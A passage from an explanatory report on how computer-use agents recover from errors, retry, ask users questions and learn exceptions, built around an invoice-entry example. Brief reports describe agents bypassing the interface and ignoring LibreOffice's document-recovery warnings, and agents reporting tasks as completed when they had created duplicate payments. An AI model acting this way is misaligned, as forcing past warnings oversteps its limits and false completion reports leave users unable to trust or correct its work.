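RoTS takes its training examples from single steps that pass several checks. Each example contains the instruction, the history, the current screenshot and the action to learn. The history can include a mistake, but the model learns only the action that follows it, so it practices correcting the mistake without learning to make it. Like DAgger, RoTS collects corrections on the screens that agents actually reach, but it uses models instead of a human demonstrator.

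To see which part of the data mattered, the researchers trained the same small model on four sets of 100,000 examples. The human data came from AgentNet. These are the results in percentages, with the last column counting OSWorld tasks that the model completed in all four of four runs:

| Training examples | Recognizes the error | Success after an error | OSWorld success | Success in all four runs |
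|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's work, no corrections | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| 10% people correcting their own errors | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| 10% corrections of agents' errors | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| All from agents' runs, 10% corrections | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The second and third rows differ only in whose errors the corrections address. Corrections to people's errors barely helped, while the same number of corrections to agents' errors raised success after an error from 11.5% to 19.5%. People and agents seem to make different mistakes, so a clerk who deliberately records a few mistakes and fixes might miss the ones her agent will make. However, this experiment changed a model's weights, so it provides little direct evidence about written skills.

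More correction data didn't always help. OSWorld success peaked when corrections made up 10% of the examples. At 30%, it fell to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections. The finished models also sometimes used steps to reconsider work that was already correct.

Trained on 800,000 examples, RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks on average, and 33.8% of tasks succeeded in all four runs. OpenCUA-32B, a model of similar size, averaged 34.1%, with 15.5% of tasks succeeding in all four runs. The two models differ in much more than recovery training, so the smaller experiment is better evidence of what the corrections contributed.

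Developers can also use an agent's failures to improve it without retraining the model. In *Learning from Failure*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose an agent's failed runs and write changes to the software around the agent, with light human review. OpenCUA-72B's success rate on OSWorld rose from 42.3% to 48.9%. This learning happens between runs, so it can stop the agent from repeating a failure but doesn't repair the run in which the failure first occurred.

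### How much repair is worth

Repair changes the earlier calculation, in which an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step finished 70 steps cleanly about 49% of the time. Let $\epsilon$ be the error rate per step, $T$ the number of steps and $r$ the share of errors that the agent repairs. The chance of finishing with no unrepaired error is

$P = \bigl(1 - \epsilon(1-r)\bigr)^T$

If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave lasting damage, and

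$P = 0.998^{70} \approx 0.87$

To reach 95%, it would have to repair about 93% of its errors. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every error has the same chance of repair, and that repairs don't count toward the step limit or cause further errors. Real errors come in clusters, and the GUI-RobustEval results suggest that an error becomes harder to repair the longer it goes unnoticed.

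An 80% repair rate is also hard to reach, because the agent has to notice an error and then fix it. An agent that noticed 90% of errors and fixed 89% of those would just reach 80%.

False alarms can also cause failures. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and one in ten of the needless repairs breaks something. Then another 0.2% of steps cause damage, and the chance of a clean finish drops from 87% to about 76%. In the clerk's task, a false alarm is worst at Submit, because the natural repair is to submit again.

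### When to try again

Retrying an action helps if the fault is transient. If a page fails to load 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that three attempts all fail is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. Retrying doesn't help if the fault is persistent, as with the retry button in RealGUINoise that always led back to the same error page.

The agent usually can't tell which kind of fault it faces, but each failed retry is evidence. Let $s$ be the share of faults that are persistent, and $q$ the chance that a retry fails when the fault is transient. After $k$ failed retries,

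$P(\text{persistent}) = \dfrac{s}{s + (1-s)\,q^k}$

If 20% of failures are persistent ($s$) and a retry fails 30% of the time when the fault is temporary ($q$), the probability of a persistent fault is 45% after one failed retry, 74% after two and 90% after three. A limit of two or three retries is reasonable under these assumptions. When a server needs ten minutes to restart, quick retries aren't independent, and a pause between them matters more than their number.

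The agent's own mistakes often persist as well, since a model that misread an icon once will probably misread it again on the same screen. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a loop breaker that forces the agent to try something else. If an action repeatedly has no visible effect, the agent must perform it another way, for example through a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen comes up three times without progress, the agent must change its whole approach, perhaps by editing the file with a program instead of through the menus.

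In robotic process automation, whether to retry a failed step depends on what caused the failure. UiPath's *Business Exception Vs Application Exception* separates technical faults, called application exceptions, from problems with the data, called business exceptions. If a financial program freezes while a robot is entering phone numbers, trying again may work once the program recovers. But the program will always reject a phone number that lacks a digit, so it is better to notify a person. UiPath's queue manager retries application exceptions if the developer has turned on automatic retries, and by default doesn't retry business exceptions.

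REFramework, UiPath's template for building such robots, calls the technical kind a "system exception". In the UiPath forum thread *REFramework*, A_Learner describes a project with a limit of three retries, and a reply explains that the framework retries a system exception up to the limit in its settings file. ServiceNow, another vendor, makes the same distinction. According to *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub*, ServiceNow's software retries only application exceptions, and the developer sets the maximum number of attempts and the delay between them.

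Of the clerk's four difficult invoices, the one with the expired login involves a system exception, though a retry can work only after someone signs in. The euro invoice and the duplicate are business exceptions, and retrying them would only repeat the wrong entry. The wrong Harlow raises neither kind of exception. The developer of a conventional robot decides in advance which conditions count as exceptions, but a computer-use agent with only the clerk's skill has to recognize them itself.

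### The submission that timed out

Suppose the agent presses Submit and the page hangs for a minute before the browser shows a timeout error. This system exception needs more care than others because the server may already have posted the invoice. The usual rule for a technical fault is to try again, but here that could post the invoice twice.

*RetryBench* (2026) lists three possibilities after a timeout. The request may have failed before it did anything, it may still be running, or it may have finished but the result isn't visible yet. Retrying completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two.

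The agent should therefore look for the invoice before it touches Submit again:

| What the agent finds in the list of invoices | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice, entered a minute ago | Submit worked, but the confirmation got lost | Check the record, note its reference number and finish |
| The invoice, entered three weeks ago | The supplier sent it twice | Stop and tell the clerk |
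| No such invoice | Submit failed, or the server is still working on it | Wait, refresh the list and look again |

The last row is the difficult case. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on tasks such as billing customers and sending emails. The agents called simulated services directly instead of working through a screen, and were told to do everything exactly once. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

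Li proves that checking alone cannot remove this risk. Suppose the request never arrived. To complete the task, the agent must eventually submit again, say after five minutes. Now suppose the original request arrived but takes effect after ten minutes. The agent sees the same thing for the first five minutes, so it submits again, and the company gets two bills.

Waiting solves the problem only if the longest possible delay is known. With the fixed 90-second delay, duplicates fell from 61% to 1% when the software waited two minutes before checking. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

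A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. In Li's tests, allowing a key on every request that needed one lowered the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it for the second. An agent that clicks through a form usually can't add a key, so the clerk depends on her accounting program to prevent duplicates. A program that refuses a second bill with the same supplier and invoice number gives her much the same protection.

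She can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because in 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed. The skill's final check would also pass, as it would for the supplier's repeated invoice.

Blocking duplicates doesn't tell the agent whether its first attempt worked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which software lost the reply to a request. When the software had protection against duplicates but no way to check what had happened, it created no duplicates in 100 trials, but the outcome remained unknown in all of them. Once it also checked the target system's records, it resolved every one. In the clerk's program, a refusal such as "this invoice number already exists" is a useful clue, but the agent still has to open the existing record to see whether it entered that bill a minute ago or a colleague did three weeks earlier.

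## When should the agent stop and ask the user?

Suppose the clerk's accounting program warns that it already has an invoice from this supplier with the same number. The agent could discard the new record, submit it anyway, or stop and ask her. Asking takes some of her time, but a wrong guess could mean paying the supplier twice or not at all.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, and $h$ the probability that the action would be right if the clerk decided. A wrong action costs $L$. Asking costs $c$, which covers the interruption as well as the time she spends answering. If the agent acts alone, its expected loss is $(1-q)L$. If it asks, the expected loss is $c + (1-h)L$, because the clerk can be wrong too. Asking is better when

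$c + (1-h)L < (1-q)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h - q > \dfrac{c}{L}$

If the clerk is right 99% of the time and a question costs $2, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below these levels:

| Cost of a wrong action | Ask if $q$ is below |
|---|---|
| $5 | 0.59 |
| $20 | 0.89 |
| $200 | 0.98 |
| $2,000 | 0.989 |

An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask about a $200 payment but go ahead if a mistake would cost $5, such as a badly named file. If a mistake would cost $2 or less, asking costs at least as much as the mistake, so the agent shouldn't ask even when it would certainly get it wrong.

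The clerk's euro invoice is an easy case. In the earlier example of three companies with different rules, $q$ was at most one third on average, so asking is worthwhile once a mistake costs more than about $3.

The loss also depends on when a mistake is caught. Choosing Harlow Packaging instead of Harlow Paper takes a few seconds to fix before the agent presses Submit, and much longer afterwards. An agent with several small doubts about an invoice can ask about all of them just before Submit, so it interrupts the clerk only once. It should first check any information it can get without the clerk, such as the existing record that a duplicate warning refers to.

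The rule's reliability depends on how accurately the agent estimates $q$. A calibrated agent that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time, but an overconfident one might report 99% and be right only 90% of the time. For a $200 payment, the overconfident agent would follow the rule and act alone, losing $20 on average, when asking would have cost $4.

### Scoring confidence at every step

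An agent can decide when to ask by rating its confidence in each action before taking it. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a phone agent to output a confidence score from 1 to 5 with every action. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the agent hands that step to a person.

To create the training data, the researchers ran an existing agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, on real phones with GPT-4o as a critic. At each step, the critic proposed its own action and scored the agent's. The agent's action went ahead only if it scored a 5. Otherwise the critic's action replaced it, so the run could continue past the mistake and yield scores for later steps. The researchers then checked and corrected the runs and trained the agent to predict both the action and the score.

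The resulting agent completed 88.2% of the researchers' own test tasks, counting the steps on which it got help. OS-Atlas with further training but no help completed 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues report a precision of over 70% for the agent's requests for help. If precision has its usual meaning, up to three in ten were unnecessary.

They also tried 50 instructions on live phones:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
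|---|---|
| OS-Atlas alone | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, with GPT-4o answering | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, with a person answering | 70% |

The same agent did more than twice as well when a person answered its questions. In the rule's terms, GPT-4o's $h$ was hardly higher than the agent's $q$ on the steps that mattered, so asking GPT-4o helped little. This is a reason for caution about sending an agent's questions to another model instead of the clerk. Even with a person available, the agent failed 15 of the 50 tasks. It may have been confidently wrong on some of them, and it was limited to ten steps per task.

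A clerk can't retrain her agent, but she can write "ask if you are unsure" in the skill. In a comparison on the main test tasks, prompting for interaction raised the success rate of two general models, GPT-4o from 39.1% to 46.6% and GLM-4V-Plus from 4.3% to 47.8%. It lowered OS-Atlas's success rate from 14.3% to 9.9%, apparently because the extra instruction made this specialized model worse at following its other instructions. These models are all old now. The large jump for GLM-4V-Plus is also hard to interpret without knowing how often it asked, since an agent that hands over every step will do exactly as well as its helper.

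The scores have two weaknesses for the clerk. With a single threshold, the agent handles a doubtful click on a menu the same way as a doubtful click on Submit, although the decision rule requires a much higher threshold for Submit. The agent also learned its scores largely from GPT-4o's judgments. If GPT-4o, too, failed to flag a euro invoice entered in dollars, the agent would have learned to give that mistake a high confidence score.

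### Recognizing situations that call for a question

An agent can instead look for features of the situation that make acting alone risky. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, sort screens into normal ones and four types they call untrustworthy. In the clerk's work, these might be:

- an anomaly, such as a crash or an expired login
- a sensitive action, such as approving a payment
- missing information, such as the rule for euro invoices
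- several acceptable choices, such as two bank accounts that could pay the bill

If the agent classifies a screen as untrustworthy, it must ask the user a question. It then uses the answer to choose an action, and can't ask again about the same screen. Unlike in OS-Kairos, the user answers in words and doesn't have to take over the phone or computer.

Wu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. Existing agents correctly classified between 46.5% and 61.0% of the test screens, while the researchers' own 7-billion-parameter model correctly classified 80.2%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 187 screens, 82 of them normal. On such a set, an agent that always answered "normal" would have scored 44%.

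They also measured how often agents chose the right action. These are the results in percentages for the strongest existing model and the larger version of the VeriOS agent:

| Type of screen | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | VeriOS, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Anomaly | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| Sensitive action | 77.8 | 94.1 |
| Missing information | 21.4 | 73.2 |
| Several choices | 16.7 | 47.6 |

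The gain is largest for missing information, the category that fits the euro invoice, but that category has only about 14 test screens. Part of the gain presumably comes from the instructions in the answers. Even so, the VeriOS agent chose the wrong action on about half of the screens with several choices, so to benefit from asking, an agent must also be able to turn the reply into the correct click.

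Old answers can also make an agent less accurate. Adding question-and-answer pairs to the prompts of untrained models on normal screens lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL from 37.8% to 30.5%. The 72-billion-parameter version lost only about one point.

An accuracy of 80% doesn't show how many errors were needless questions and how many were missed ones. For the clerk, this matters a great deal, because most of her screens are normal, whereas more than half of the screens in this test were not. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a question on just 1% of normal screens, independently each time. Over a 25-step invoice, the chance of at least one needless question is

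$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22$

The clerk would then have to answer needless questions on more than one ordinary invoice in five.

Classifying single screenshots also can't catch a duplicate invoice if the accounting program gives no warning. Wu and colleagues' agent generalized to some extent when they left one of the four types out of its training, but each of those types was visible on the screen or in the instruction.

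*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses a separate module to decide, after each successful action, whether the agent needs the user's input. If the agent is ordering coffee, for example, it might ask how sweet the user likes it. Checking at that point works well for the next choice on a form. For an irreversible action such as Submit, the check has to come after the previous step, because asking after submission is too late.

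### Keeping every plausible action

A third method comes from robotics. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which lets a robot act without asking only if a single action remains plausible. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may see a metal bowl and a plastic one. If both remain plausible, it asks which bowl the person means.

KnowNo first has a language model propose several possible next actions, plus the option that none of them is right. The model then gives each option $y$ a score $p(y)$. To decide which scores are high enough, the developer needs a calibration set of $n$ situations for which the right action is known, and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. The method ranks the scores that the model gave to the right actions, from highest to lowest, and takes the one in position

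$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$

as the cutoff $\tau$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cutoff:

$C = \{\, y : p(y) \ge \tau \,\}$

If $C$ contains exactly one action, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose a developer calibrates an invoice agent on 99 invoices and accepts a 5% error rate. The cutoff is then the 95th-highest score. If the next invoice comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the top 95, which puts it at or above the cutoff. This argument, known as conformal prediction, gives the guarantee

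$P(\text{right action is in } C) \ge 1-\alpha$

As long as the person always chooses correctly when asked, the agent ends up with the wrong action at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the model's scores aren't accurate probabilities. If the scores are poor, the cutoff will be low, so many options will remain and the agent will ask more often.

A 5% error rate at each step would be far too high for a 25-step invoice. If errors were independent, the agent would process only about 28% of invoices without an error. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences so that the guarantee covers the complete task.

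The guarantee holds on average over situations like those in the calibration set. Like the earlier guarantee for behaviour cloning, it can hold even if the agent gets every euro invoice wrong, as long as those invoices are rare. If the calibration set contains only dollar invoices, the guarantee doesn't apply to a euro invoice. The model might give "enter 1,200 in the amount field" a score of 0.97 and every other option a score near zero. Only that action would then reach the cutoff, so the agent would enter the invoice in dollars without asking the user.

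Edge cases are by definition missing from the demonstrations, and they will often be missing from the calibration data for the same reason. The clerk also has only one recording, which is far too little for calibration. A developer could pool data from many companies, but the guarantee would then be an average over those companies and might not hold at hers. The developer would also have to recalibrate after switching to a new model, because the old cutoff was set using the old model's scores.

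### What agents do when a task requires a question

Most tests of computer-use agents don't let the agent ask questions. An exception is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long office and everyday tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators. In six of the tasks, something is missing, ambiguous or invalid, and the agent has to notice this and ask a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and may answer only from facts prepared for the task, so the agent can't get the whole solution by asking a vague question.

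One of the six is the original version of the visa task described earlier, in which the only certificate on file is for $12,000, short of the required $18,000. The agent should stop and ask the user for further evidence, but weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

The benchmark scores the final state of the applications, using about 27 checkpoints per task on average, so asking the user helps when the answer lets the agent do something correctly, such as attach the right certificate. On the six tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 earned an average progress score of 52.0%, and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. Across all 108 tasks, both scored about 49%.

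These results are weak evidence about asking, because there are only six tasks and most of the checkpoints concern other work, such as filling in the rest of the form. An agent could ask the right question and lose points elsewhere, or get most of the points without asking when it should have. A score based on the final state also doesn't measure how many needless questions the agent asked.

In the researchers' reading of the runs, agents often noticed only part of the problem, or guessed when they should have asked. Even so, asking was not among the hardest of the benchmark's ten kinds of difficulty. Agents scored lowest when they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items, or reconcile conflicting sources. An agent can't ask the user about the conflict between $12,000 and $18,000 if it hasn't noticed it.

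### What users want, and what questions cost them

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied eight blind people who used a computer-use agent in their own work for three weeks. The agent ran on GPT-5 and reported its actions through the participants' screen readers. Participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, including Word and Excel, and it fully completed 52.5% of them.

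In interviews, participants said they wanted the agent to ask for missing information and check its assumptions. They also wanted it to explain and confirm actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting content, changing settings or handling sensitive data. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Many failures occurred when the agent carried on instead of pausing or asking for clarification. Some participants stopped giving the agent the types of tasks it had repeatedly failed at, and some never trusted it with banking or passwords.

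The study is small, and people who can't see the screen may have stronger reasons to want explanations. But a sighted clerk working in another window isn't watching the agent either.

The participants' wishes fit the decision rule quite well, since missing information lowers $q$ and an action that is hard to undo raises $L$. They did not ask for confirmation at every step. Some wanted help only when they got stuck, and one didn't necessarily want the agent to do the whole task.

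Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) raise similar concerns in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, using different methods. They reviewed 11 agents, interviewed eight designers, engineers and researchers, and then had 20 people book holiday rentals or shop online with an agent that a researcher was secretly operating. The resulting design considerations include handling unclear requests, getting permission for high-impact actions, and clearly signalling when the agent is waiting for the user. They don't specify how often an agent should ask, which they think designers need to test for each product.

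Frequent questions have a cost beyond the minutes they take. If the agent asks the clerk to confirm every invoice and the first 50 are all correct, she may approve the next one without reading it. Suppose she reads a question properly with probability $a$ and otherwise accepts whatever the agent proposes. Her overall chance of being right falls from $h$ to $ah + (1-a)q$, so the condition for asking becomes

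$a\,(h - q) > \dfrac{c}{L}$

For a $200 payment that the agent is 95% likely to get right, a question that costs $2 is worth asking only if the user reads more than one in four of the agent's questions. Adding confirmations to make an agent safer can make it worse, because each needless question leaves the user with less attention for the next.

### A question worth answering

The wording affects how much attention a question gets. After the duplicate warning, an agent could ask, "A warning appeared. Continue?" The clerk would have to open the accounting program to find out what this means, and "yes" is the quickest way to make the message go away. A better question might read as follows (an illustration, not real output):

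> Invoice 4471 from Harlow Paper, for $1,200, is already in the accounts. Dana entered it on 12 May under reference AP-2093. I have filled in a new record from today's email but have not pressed Submit. Should I discard the new record, submit it as a separate bill, or do something else? If you don't answer by 5 p.m., I will leave the new record as a draft.

The first two sentences give the clerk evidence she can check, which matters because the agent can be wrong about why it is stuck. In the study with blind users, for example, the agent reported that Word had no option for custom margins when it had only failed to find the option. With the reference number, the clerk can open the earlier record and see whether the two invoices match.

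The message also makes clear what the agent has already done. Otherwise, she might assume it had submitted the new record and look for a bill to cancel, or assume it hadn't started and enter the invoice herself.

The options describe different outcomes, so she can't answer with a reflexive "yes." The "something else" option covers cases the agent hasn't thought of, such as a supplier reusing an invoice number by mistake. Her answer settles this invoice, and she may also want to save that answer for later runs.

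The last sentence sets a default. The user can easily delete or finish a draft, but recovering a second payment may take weeks. The agent should never treat silence as approval for an action like Submit, because silence most likely means that nobody has read the message.

### When nobody is there to answer

The clerk may want the agent to work through a folder of invoices overnight. It can still prepare questions, but she won't see them until morning. If $w$ is the cost of waiting for her, the agent should leave an invoice for her when

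$h - q > \dfrac{c + w}{L}$

For an invoice due in three weeks, waiting costs practically nothing, so the agent should defer a $200 payment if it is less than 98% sure. If a $20 late fee applies at midnight, the threshold drops to 88%. The agent may then be right to pay despite some doubt, provided the company has authorized it to make such payments.

The agent can leave the suspected duplicate as a draft, write down its question and go on to the next email. If eight euro invoices raise the same question, it can ask about all eight at once in the morning. If the login expires, the agent should stop the run, because every remaining invoice needs the accounting program. It should also send the clerk a message outside its own window, which she might not check until she comes to collect the results. When the agent reaches a retry limit, it must likewise choose whether to set one item aside or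 end the run.

An agent with nobody to ask should still not force its way past an obstacle, though agents sometimes do. *OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. In one run, the agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Before an unattended run starts, the developer or the company therefore needs to rule out steps such as resetting the clerk's password.

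In the morning, the clerk needs a list that sorts the invoices into four groups: finished, waiting for an answer, never reached, and outcome unknown, such as when a submission timed out. A summary such as "37 of 40 invoices processed" would leave her to find the other three. The agent should check the current records before acting on her reply to a question, because a colleague may have entered the same invoice in the meantime.

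## How can exceptions be taught?

When the clerk answers the agent's question about a euro invoice, her answer settles that invoice. To settle the next one as well, the rule has to reach the agent, and there are several routes that ask very different amounts of her:

| Method | What the clerk does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rule | Types a few sentences | The skill |
| Correct the agent during a run | Watches, or answers a call for help, and shows the right action | The skill, or the model's weights |
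| Record the exception | Waits for a suitable invoice and records how she handles it | The skill |
| Have a model generate alternatives | Nothing beyond the original recording | The model's weights |

### Writing the rule into the skill

Writing a rule is usually the easiest way to teach an exception, because the clerk doesn't need an example of it. She does need to think of the exception, and a template can help. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowserBC, a system that turns recordings of people's browsing into skills with fixed headings. Besides the steps, each skill covers when it applies, what must be true before the agent starts, what shows the task is finished, how it tends to fail, how to recover, and what the agent must not do. The draft made from the clerk's recording has nothing under the last three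 headings.

A model can't fill in those headings from a clean recording without making something up. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a system in which the model that drafts a skill must include stop conditions and completion checks, but may give recovery advice only if the recording supports it. If the recording leaves something unresolved, the model must either write a check the agent can make on the screen or state the limitation. This policy is sensible because invented advice could be worse than none. But the researchers kept only complete, successful demonstrations, 350 in all, which probably contained little recovery to learn from.

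They tested the skills on 64 office and everyday tasks from a benchmark called MyPCBench and 286 from OSWorld. Each model wrote its own skills and then used them. Average scores rose by 4.7 to 10.5 points on MyPCBench and by 3.1 to 7.5 on OSWorld. The researchers also reused the MyPCBench skills, unedited, on a changed version of each task, such as a flight booking with a different destination, date and seat. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of fully completed tasks out of 64:

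| Model | Same task, no skill | Same task, with skill | Changed task, no skill | Changed task, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Across the four models, skills added 32 successes on the demonstrated tasks and 22 on the changed ones, so much of the benefit carried over. The changes affected names, values and constraints within the same application, so the changed tasks mostly resemble the clerk's next dollar invoice and only occasionally her euro one.

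One published case gives an example of a useful rule. The agent had to book a restaurant table for ten and look up three fallback restaurants before confirming the booking. The skill included instructions to recheck fields that may reset when the agent moves between pages, and to leave the final confirmation until the other steps were done. GPT-5.5 scored 100 out of 100 with this skill and 55 with the guidance that two other methods produced from the same recording. A similar rule about rechecking fields would also help the clerk's agent after an expired login.

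Rules help less when the agent knows what to do but can't do it. Jiang and colleagues set up 30 desktop cases to separate this problem from not knowing what to do. The agent solved 11 without a skill and six more with one. In one of the six, it knew the command for unpacking an archive but ran it from the wrong folder. The skill included instructions to start from the Desktop and check that the unpacked folder appeared there. The agent failed the other 13 cases, where it typed into the wrong window, got stuck in dialogs and file pickers, or couldn't recover from an earlier error. The researchers deliberately included easy and very hard cases, so the six in 30 shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often a skill helps.

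BrowserBC's skills raised the number of successes from 156 to 210 on 258 browser tasks, and from 50 to 104 on 152 tasks on live websites. The success rate rose more on the live websites, by 36 percentage points compared with 21. But there the model that wrote the skills could draw on the tasks' scoring rubrics, which a clerk's recording doesn't include.

A relevant skill can also do harm. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran 87 tasks with and without skills in nine setups (three models in each of three agent programs). The agents worked largely through files and commands instead of a screen. Average success rose by 5 to 20 points in all nine setups, but on 32 of the tasks the same skills helped in some setups and hurt in others. For an exam-scheduling task, the skills recommended integer programming, a mathematical method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash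 succeeded in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5, in the same agent program, succeeded every time with the skills, and in one run it switched to a simpler method after its first one failed. Some of the 32 mixed results must be luck, since each setup had only three attempts at a task, but DeepSeek's drop from three successes to none is large.

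Cheng and colleagues derive 17 recommendations for people who write skills. Several concern exceptions:

- State the cases in which the skill does not apply.
- Say what must change before the agent retries, and when it should stop or switch methods.
- Say which changes make an earlier check invalid, so that the agent repeats it.
- Don't let the agent relax the definition of success in order to finish a repair.

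For the clerk, the third recommendation would mean checking the supplier again if the agent has had to refill the form. The recommendations come from comparing skills that worked with skills that didn't, and the two groups differ in many ways at once. The researchers say the effect of each recommendation still needs a controlled test.

### Correcting the agent where it goes wrong

A rule written in advance addresses the mistakes that the clerk expects. Corrections during a run address the ones that the agent actually makes. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced for this, repeats a loop. In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), slightly adapted, it runs as follows:

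1. Train a first policy $\hat\pi_1$ on the demonstrator's recordings, which form the data set $D$.
2. In round $i$, let the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ and the current learner $\hat\pi_i$ share control: $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the demonstrator's action goes through with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner's does. As $\beta_i$ falls towards zero, the learner increasingly determines which screens come up.
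3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done on every screen $s$ from that round, whoever was in control.
4. Add these labelled screens to $D$, which keeps everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy on all of it, with a loss $\ell$ that penalizes disagreement with the demonstrator, and return to step 2:

$\hat\pi_{i+1} = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{s \in D} \ell\bigl(\pi(s), \pi^*(s)\bigr)$

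Suppose the learner picks Harlow Packaging in step 2, then types the invoice number. In step 3 the clerk sees a half-filled form for the wrong company and says she would reopen the supplier list. Her own recordings could never have contained that screen paired with that action.

To see why this reduces compounding error, let the learner control the first $t$ steps of a task and the demonstrator the rest, and call the expected total cost $J_t$. Then $J_0$ is the demonstrator's own cost and $J_T$ is the learner's. Going from $J_{t-1}$ to $J_t$ hands just one more decision to the learner, on a screen that the learner itself has reached. If it agrees with the demonstrator there, nothing changes. If it disagrees, which happens with probability $e'_t$, the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards and the damage is at most $u$. Adding up the steps gives

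$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (J_t - J_{t-1}) \le u\sum_{t=1}^{T} e'_t = uT\epsilon'$

where $\epsilon'$ is the learner's average error rate on its own screens. This is the earlier bound that grows with $T$ instead of its square, and DAgger trains on the screens that $\epsilon'$ measures.

Collecting the labels makes $\epsilon'$ small only if the model learns from them. Ross and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the procedure must find a policy that does well on the screens that policy reaches. In their experiments, the procedure beat earlier methods at racing in Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

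The labelling is a lot of work for a person. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, a planning program supplied the right actions for the Mario game, but a human supplied them for the racing game. Twenty invoices of 25 steps each would give the clerk 500 screens to label, most of them ordinary. She would also need a test copy of the accounts, because the learner has to be free to make mistakes. She couldn't run DAgger on her agent anyway, because neither recording feature retrains the model.

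She can still apply the principle by focusing on the agent's actual mistakes instead of ones she imagines. The GUI-RobustEval experiment described earlier supports this, since corrections of agents' errors helped a model much more than people's corrections of their own errors did. If the agent has confused the two Harlows, she can write a line such as "compare the full supplier name with the PDF before going on" in a minute, and it will apply from the next run.

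*See and Switch* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-teaching system that prompts a person for help only where a demonstration stops working. In one example, a person teaches a robot to measure a voltage by guiding its arm to the contact point once, and the robot replays the movement. The replay fails if a small door covers the contact, because nobody has shown the robot how to open it.

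At each moment, software compares the view from a camera on the robot's hand with views from earlier runs. If the view is unfamiliar, it raises an alarm and the user decides what happens next:

- If the situation really is new, the user demonstrates what to do from there. The system splits the old movement $s$ at that point into $s_A$ and $s_B$. After $s_A$ the robot now has two options, $\{s_B, s_{\text{new}}\}$, and the software retrains a small classifier to choose between them from the camera image.
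- If it was a false alarm, the user approves and the robot continues. The system adds the new images to its examples of the familiar situation but creates no branch.

The clerk's "this is fine" is easy to overlook, but an agent that saves only her corrections will keep asking about the same harmless pop-up.

Eight people, nearly all new to this kind of teaching, taught the robot three tasks. When they guided the arm by hand, a demonstration took 17 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the task. With one demonstration per option, the classifier chose the right branch 81% of the time, and two further runs per option raised this to 91%. The alarm was less reliable, exceeding 90% accuracy at only 47 of the 79 decision points. Users raised the alarm themselves during the sessions, and Vanc and colleagues later tested the automatic version on the recorded images. The study shows that people can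 teach branches quickly once somebody has noticed the problem.

Accuracy also fell when the camera couldn't see a relevant detail, such as whether the door was open. The clerk's duplicate invoice presents the same problem, because the evidence isn't on any screen the agent visits. The robot system's branches can't rejoin, so a user who has opened the door must also demonstrate the measurement again. The clerk can avoid this repetition with a written skill, which needs only the instruction "then continue with attaching the PDF".

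### Recording the exception

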